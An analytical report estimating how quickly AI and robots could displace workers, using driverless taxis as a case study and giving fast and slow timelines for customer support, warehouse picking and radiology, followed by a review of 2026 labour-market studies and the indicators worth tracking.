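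Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also depend on how quickly machines learn new tasks. Their full model lets workers move between tasks. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If that continues, average income in 2060 will be only 13 percent above its present trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines can do the last tasks. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will come only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

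Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, which they acknowledge is a weakness in the historical part of their work. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest Jones scenario cited there. Much of this dispute is about the capability clock, so the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts is not evidence that employers would be slow to use AI that already worked.

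Neither calculation measures displacement. Binder estimates how far output could grow before labour ran short, and Jones and Tonetti estimate income. Both assume that displaced workers find something else to do. For the hours left in an occupation, the sum is simpler:

share of hours left = share of tasks that stay human × growth in output

If people still do one task in 20 and output does not change, 5 percent of the original working hours remain. Output would have to grow tenfold to keep half of the original hours, and no ordinary occupation could grow that much in three months.

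But people sometimes have to be present for much longer than their tasks take. Managers can combine clerks' leftover tasks into fewer full-time jobs, but care work is harder to combine. A care worker alone on a night shift may spend only half an hour calming a resident with dementia, but nobody can predict when. Even if robots did everything else, the care home would still have to pay a worker for the whole night.

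### Driverless taxis as a test of the method

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has already passed through several binding limits. The table's last column is a judgement, because more than one limit usually applied at once.

| Period | Waymo's service | Limit that probably bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | From one driverless trip in Austin to a public service around Phoenix | Capability |
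| 2022 to August 2023 | Driverless rides in San Francisco, at first for staff | Permits |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | Gradual opening of San Francisco and Los Angeles | Public trust and mapping |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Growth from 1,500 to nearly 3,900 cars | Vehicles |
| Autumn 2026 | About 4,000 cars in 15 cities | Vehicles in new cities, permits on freeways, possibly demand in California |

In 2015 a blind man rode through Austin in a Google car with no driver, steering wheel or pedals. The project, now called Waymo, first offered the public rides without a safety driver five years later, in the Phoenix area. In San Francisco, Waymo began driverless rides for its staff in March 2022, but California did not let it run a paid, round-the-clock service throughout the city until August 2023. Its software could already drive there, so permits were probably the main limit during those 17 months.

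The same decision covered Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. Cruise had talked of expanding from 100 cars to 5,000. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. According to the state's motor vehicle department, Cruise staff first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, eleven weeks after the approval.

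Cruise stopped its taxis across the country within days, recalled 950 cars to update their software, and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. A law firm hired to investigate blamed the suspension largely on poor leadership at Cruise. Waymo kept its permits, so this was not a limit on the whole industry, but a company whose technology works can still lose years because regulators no longer trust it.

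Waymo's expansion has also been slowed by the need to map each new city and adapt its software to it, though this now seems to take less time. In Phoenix, Waymo took almost two years to go from its first paid rides to a driverless service for everyone. It started in San Diego and Tampa on September 1, 2026 (Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026), and opened to everyone there six weeks later, on October 14 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). At the end of October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

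As the other limits eased, Waymo ran short of cars. It had about 200 in Phoenix in late 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and 1,500 in total the following spring (CBT News, *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*). In *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), Waymo said it needed more vehicles to meet demand and announced a factory in Arizona to equip them.

Waymo's rides have grown with its fleet. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By October it averaged more than 500,000 a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), about half the million a week that its co-chief executive had expected by the end of the year (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*).

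The supply of cars may no longer be the main limit in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to show that Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell 3 percent. Nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, but Waymo may also have been preparing new areas or recovering from a pause in freeway service. In November the state barred driverless cars from freeways and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide, so permits were a limit again, three years after the matter had appeared settled in San Francisco.

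Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). To reach that number, its fleet would have to double every six months, whereas it has doubled about every twelve months since spring 2025. Each car provides about 125 rides a week. If a full-time driver provides 80, the present fleet does the work of about 6,250 drivers. If the United States has the equivalent of 500,000 full-time taxi and ride-hailing drivers, replacing half of them would take 160,000 cars. Waymo would need more than five years to reach that number at its past pace and less than three at its planned pace.

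Driverless cars still need staff to clean and charge them, and remote workers helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. The plan also depends on continued funding, because Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, according to Hong.

Driverless lorries have advanced furthest in mines, where autonomous haul trucks are increasingly common. Mines have private roads and little other traffic, so the trucks need less capability and fewer permits. Progress has been less steady on public roads. Uber bought the driverless lorry company Otto in 2016 and closed that business two years later, and Waymo started a freight service in 2020 but reportedly decided to end it in 2023. Lorries also depend more on freeways than taxis, which can take slower streets when the state closes freeways to them. A long-distance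 lorry usually has no practical alternative.

A lorry that drives itself only on freeways would still displace many drivers. If 8 hours of a 10-hour trip are on the freeway, it does 80 percent of the driving, and local drivers do the rest. But someone first has to build yards near the freeways where people can hand the lorries over, and a trial of the driving software doesn't measure how long that takes.

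### Customer support by text

The estimates below apply the three-month test for displacement within weeks and count time from when AI can do most of the job in a trial. The figures are assumptions rather than forecasts, and readers can replace any of them.

For text-based customer support, the fast case assumes that most employers already use AI agents under supervision. The slow case is based on the stages of an ordinary software project.

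| Assumption | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff hours AI takes over | 90% | 70% |
| Share of employers needed, by workforce | 56% | 71% |
| Wait until that many have started | 2 weeks | 12 months |
| Choosing tasks and connecting systems | Already done | 8 months |
| Checking quality | 1 month | 3 months |
| Redesigning the work | 1 month | 5 months |
| Notice to staff or contractors | 1 month, during the redesign | 2 months |
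| **Total** | **2.5 months** | **30 months** |

No licensing requirement prevents AI from doing this kind of occupation's work, and the chips already installed could run enough agents to do it. The fast case only just meets the test. It assumes that outside contractors do much of the work and that their clients can cancel with a month's notice. If most of the staff were entitled to 60 days' notice, the total would be 3.5 months.

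The estimate depends most on how close together employers start. If it took three months instead of two weeks for enough of them to start, the total would be five months. A better model released to everyone on the same day could bring the start dates closer together, but only for employers whose agents were already connected and supervised.

### Warehouse picking

Pickers collect the goods for each order from a warehouse's shelves. Suppose that robots become able to do all of this work at the end of 2027, and that the United States has 1 million full-time pickers. If yearly output starts at Q and is multiplied by g each year, factories make this many robots in t years:

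robots made = Q × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g

| Assumption | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed compared with a person's | Equal | Half |
| Shifts per robot | 2 | 2 |
| Robots needed to replace half the hours | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| World output of humanoids at the start | 200,000 a year | 200,000 a year |
| Growth in output each year | 5.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Share of output that US warehouses get | 50% | 10% |
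| Wait for enough robots | 12 months | 42 months |
| Installing the last batch, with notice to staff alongside | 2 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **14 months** | **48 months** |

Preparing the buildings adds no time to the estimate, because employers can do it while they wait for robots. The safety standard for robots that balance is not yet published, but it also adds no time if it is published in mid-2028 as planned.

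Both cases fail the test. Even if US warehouses received every new humanoid in the world, getting enough of them would take eight months. To pass, the warehouses would also need nearly all the humanoids built before the test period began, most of which belong to someone else. Robotic arms on wheeled bases could do some of the picking, but 250,000 arms is more than five months of world output at the 2025 rate.

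The share of robots that goes to warehouses matters most. Cutting it from 50 to 10 percent in the fast case lengthens the wait from 12 to 22 months, while either halving the robots' speed or using the slower growth rate lengthens it only to about 16 months. If the occupation had 100,000 workers instead of a million, the fast case would take about four and a half months.

### Radiology

A radiologist reads X-rays and other scans, mostly on a screen, so most of the job doesn't require robots. The estimate assumes that a doctor must check and sign every report unless the law changes.

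| Assumption | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours spent reading scans | 80% | 60% |
| Time to check AI's reading, compared with reading the scan | A quarter | Half |
| Share of hours AI takes over with checks | 60% | 30% |
| Change in the law to end the checks | Not needed | 48 months |
| Share of employers needed, by workforce | 83% | 83%, after the law changes |
| Wait until that many have started | 6 months | 12 months |
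| Trial | 6 months | 12 months, while the law is changing |
| New insurance terms | Up to 12 months, during the wait and trial | 12 months, while the law is changing |
| Redesigning the work, with notice alongside | 3 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **15 months** | **66 months** |

Neither case meets the test. Hospitals could shorten the trial by running the AI on old scans with known diagnoses. But even if this took one month, insurers agreed at once, and every hospital began on the same day, the redesign would bring the total to four months.

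The time a doctor needs for each check matters most. When reading takes up 80 percent of the working week, AI can remove more than half of the hours only if a check takes less than three-eighths as long as a reading. If checks take longer than that, radiologists keep more than half of their hours for as long as the law requires the checks, however good the AI is. Cheaper readings might also lead doctors to order more scans. In the fast case, a 25 percent increase in scans would leave radiologists with half of their current hours even if every hospital used the AI.

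### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice. The lag of 8 to 13 years for personal computers already includes time for redesigning work and training staff, so adding 18 months for those steps would double-count them. It is better to add up the separate stages and use the historical lag only to check the result. The customer support estimate would have a similar problem if the wait for employers to start included the two months they then spend choosing tasks.

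Another mistake is to measure adoption time from a demonstration. The 2015 ride in Austin showed that a car could make one trip without a driver, but not that it could do most of a taxi driver's work. Counting from that ride makes adoption look about five years slower than counting from the start of the public service in Phoenix. In a city with heavy snow or many freeway trips, driverless cars may still be unable to do most of that work, so the count may not have started. The same mistake can make a forecast too fast if someone uses a video of a robot picking a few items as the starting point for predicting when a million jobs will be lost.

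A single national figure can hide differences between places and occupations that matter to workers. In September, more than 1,200 of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars were in the San Francisco area and only dozens were in Denver, according to Herger, so drivers in the two places faced very different levels of competition. The fast cases for support, picking and radiology average about ten months, but none of the three jobs would take ten months. A national estimate should therefore be the sum of the hours each occupation would lose by a given date.

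## Which signals would show that displacement is speeding up

The estimates for customer support and warehouse picking depended most on how close together employers start automating and on how many new robots go to warehouses. Nobody publishes either figure in advance, so anyone tracking whether displacement is speeding up has to use other measures. Some of these should change months before people lose work.

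### What to follow

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes US job openings, hiring and layoffs every month, and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports the October figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to update its dashboard on young workers monthly, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Epoch AI adds new estimates of computing capacity to *Economic impact of AI* at irregular intervals. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), has compared output and employment in computer programming.

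The last two columns are judgements.

| Indicator | Publisher and frequency | Latest value | Level that would change the estimate | Lead over job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: agents that chips can run | Epoch AI, irregular | Up 4.6-fold in a year | Doubles in three months | 3–12 months |
| Capacity: reducers for humanoids | Epoch AI, once (April 2026) | Enough for 500,000 robots a year | Enough for 2 million a year by the end of 2028 | 1–2 years |
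| Capacity: humanoids bought for factories and warehouses | Counterpoint Research, every few months | About 4,000 in the first half of 2026 | 50,000 in six months | About 1 year |
| Permission: licensing rules | State governments, irregular | Four companies with pilots in Utah | States with half of an occupation's workers stop requiring a person to approve each case | 6–24 months |
| Permission: insurance terms | Verisk and insurers, usually yearly | Optional AI exclusions since January 2026 | Ordinary policies cover unsupervised AI in the occupation | About 1 year |
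| Handover: tasks left to AI | Epoch AI, once (August 2026) | Under 7% of the people who do the task, for nine of ten tasks | 25% for an occupation's main tasks | 3–12 months |
| Handover: finished work sold by AI firms | Individual companies, irregular | No industry total; Intercom charges 99 cents per solved query | A tenth of an occupation's work | 3–12 months |
| Outcome: job openings | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | 4.6% in October 2026 | Falls by a third in three months, in screen industries only | 1–6 months |
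| Outcome: employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, monthly | 19% in June 2026 | Widens by 5 points in three months, or spreads to older workers | Months to years for older workers |
| Outcome: layoffs | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | Steady in October 2026 | Triple in one screen industry | None |
| Outcome: hours and output | Statistical offices, monthly or quarterly | In programming, jobs down and output up | Hours fall 10% in a quarter while output holds | None |

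The chips already installed could run enough AI agents to do the work of a single screen occupation, so growth in computing capacity matters mainly for claims about a whole country. The low estimate is that there will be capacity for 2.4 million frontier agents at the end of 2026. Doing half of US screen work during office hours would take 30 million. Capacity would grow to that level in about 20 months at the latest growth rate, or in 11 months if it doubled every three months.

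The level for humanoids matches the starting point of the fast warehouse estimate, in which US warehouses receive 100,000 robots a year. The level for reducers is a fourfold increase two years earlier than Denain and Rivière consider safe to assume. The level for licences follows from the test, which requires half of an occupation's hours to disappear. Utah has about 1 percent of the US population, so a waiver there changes little until larger states copy it.

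The job openings rate fell from 7.5 percent in March 2022 to 4 percent in December 2025. It took almost four years to fall by a little under half, so a fall of a third in three months would be a clear break. In October, however, the rate rose to its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the work. Hiring is a safer measure than openings, which are easy to misread. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford dashboard, cites research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

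A 10 percent fall in hours each quarter would still be far too slow to meet the test for displacement within weeks. If it continued, though, half of the hours would be gone in about 20 months, sooner than in the slow estimate for customer support.

Epoch AI has asked about delegated tasks only once, so the Anthropic Economic Index is useful between surveys. Anthropic released versions in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026. The index shows which tasks people bring to Claude and separates requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Later versions include use through the API, which firms need to build Claude into their own software. This use is closer to handing over work than chatting is. However, the index covers only one company's model and counts requests rather than hours of work.

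Layoff notices give more warning than layoff statistics. US employers that have to give staff 60 days' notice of a mass layoff must also notify the state, and many states publish the notices.

### What the 2026 employment studies compare

Several studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether people are already losing work to AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their comparison groups. Most of the studies sort occupations by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with.

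Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, looked at all US white-collar jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, covers permanent contracts, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives its main figures. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, by Mehdi and Frenette (2026) at Statistics Canada, separates jobs that AI might take over from jobs in which it would mostly help the worker.

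| Study | Group | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US employees aged 22–25 in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations | The same ages in the other three groups | 19% below where employment would be if it had kept pace |
| Burning Glass Institute | US white-collar jobs | Their trend before the pandemic | 1.5 million fewer jobs |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires aged 21–29 in France's most exposed occupations | Hires in the least exposed occupations | Down 28%, against 7.5% |
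| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian jobs more exposed to AI and less likely to benefit from it | Other Canadian jobs | Employment generally grew in both |

The American figure of 19 percent is the relative gap in employment growth between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the group more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed group, which produces the 19 percent gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

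The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), a US think tank, disputes that AI started the decline. Advertised vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. On this view, employers had already stopped hiring, and employment fell later as people left. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. This finding is consistent with either explanation.

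EIG's point about timing is a strong objection to blaming AI for the first part of the fall, but it explains less well why the gap was still widening in mid-2026. Dobson (2026) suggests in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* that remote work may be another cause, by making employers less willing to take on beginners. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work and interest rates, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect. AI has probably contributed to the recent widening, but nobody can yet say with much confidence by how much.

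The Burning Glass result is more fragile because it compares white-collar employment with a projection instead of with employment among other workers. If there are about 100 million white-collar jobs, the shortfall is 1.5 percent, and overestimating annual growth by a quarter of a percentage point would produce a gap that size in six years. The change since April 2023 is harder to dismiss because white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The institute suggests AI as a possible cause, but the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

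In Canada, youth hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a second Statistics Canada study, from November, found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Mehdi and Frenette mention trade tensions with the United States, rapid demographic change and adjustment after the pandemic as other possible causes of recent trends. Almost 90 percent of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*.

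The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. This could be true even if comparisons between occupations show little difference, because a weak economy can cut hiring everywhere while people from some occupations have fewer jobs to move to.

Comparing output with employment helps to distinguish displacement from a slump, in which both fall together. Insee found that employment in computer programming had declined over two years in both the United States and France while the value of the industry's output kept rising. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so could firms working their remaining staff harder or sending work abroad.

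### Why displacement may first appear as missing hires

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap for young workers comes mainly from fewer hires, and that base pay has hardly adjusted. Leaving a post empty spares an employer the expense and notice period of a dismissal, and it doesn't frighten the remaining staff. Beginners also tend to do the written, easily checked tasks that AI handles best, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

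Total employment can hide a fall in hiring for years. In France, permanent contracts held by young people in the most exposed occupations also ended 23 percent less often. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and 200 join and 200 leave each year. With the French changes, 144 would join and 154 would leave. Employment would fall by only 1 percent a year, but 56 fewer people would be hired. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, which is consistent with this example.

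Counting every missing hire as a lost job would overstate displacement. In the same calculation, 46 of the 56 missing hires correspond to people who stayed in their jobs, so their posts never became vacant. Le Monde Informatique reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the French occupations most exposed to AI. If the same proportions applied there, most of those missing hires would reflect lower turnover rather than machines taking over the work.

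Fast displacement might not show up in the ADP payroll data at first. The sample includes only full-time employees, so it misses freelancers. The main results also cover only firms that stayed in the data throughout, few of which are very small. Anyone watching for displacement within weeks should also track orders at outsourcing companies and freelance marketplaces.

### False alarms

Announcements of new robot factories are weak evidence of job displacement until customers put the robots to work. In August, for example, Tesla was still making far fewer robots than its Fremont line is meant to produce. Actual output can also mislead. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that Chinese mass production has run ahead of proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough. Repeat orders from the same warehouse or factory would be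 better evidence than the opening of a robot factory.

Companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons, according to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. If AI really replaced the staff, the firm should keep producing about as much as before without hiring contractors to do the same work.

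Pilots and light use are also poor signals. In a survey of French firms with at least 20 employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that about two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those had seen productivity gains. Heavy use need not mean job losses either, since euro area manufacturing and services firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, 2026). A pilot becomes informative when the employer stops checking every result or extends the system to all its sites.

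Rapid growth from a tiny base is most misleading for robots. If the 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 each replaced three people, they did the work of 0.02 percent of Americans in mainly physical jobs. Four times as many humanoids would raise that share to only 0.08 percent. Sales can also grow fast for products that have little to do with most jobs. Denain and Rivière report, for example, that sales of robotic lawn mowers have been growing by more than 300 percent a year.

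### The robotics questions on Metaculus

In April 2026 Epoch AI and Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, opened a series of questions on the future of robotics. Participants can revise their forecasts at any time, so a forecast's movement over several weeks is more useful than its level on one day. A sharp rise after a factory announcement should carry less weight than one after customers reorder. Forecasters also read shipment reports, so a rise in both shipments and forecasts should not count as two separate signals.

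### Combinations that would make "within weeks" credible

Three changes together would signal that AI is displacing contractors' computer work faster. First, clients who together buy more than half of this work would already have AI agents doing it under supervision. Then a new model would make so few mistakes that its work no longer needed checking, and it would cost less than the contractors. Finally, orders would drop sharply at many unrelated outsourcing firms in the same month, while the clients' own output held steady.

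For screen work done by employees, the first two changes would have to come with layoff notices from hundreds of employers within a few weeks of each other. A cluster of notices at one company, or at several companies that had all lost customers, would not be enough. Because the notice period takes two of the three months, the notices would have to follow the new model almost immediately.

For better software to speed up the displacement of physical work, the robots would already have to be on site, about 250,000 of them in the warehouse example. Insurers and safety rules would also have to allow them to run without close supervision. Because so few humanoids exist today, a build-up on this scale should show in shipment figures many months before the software arrives.
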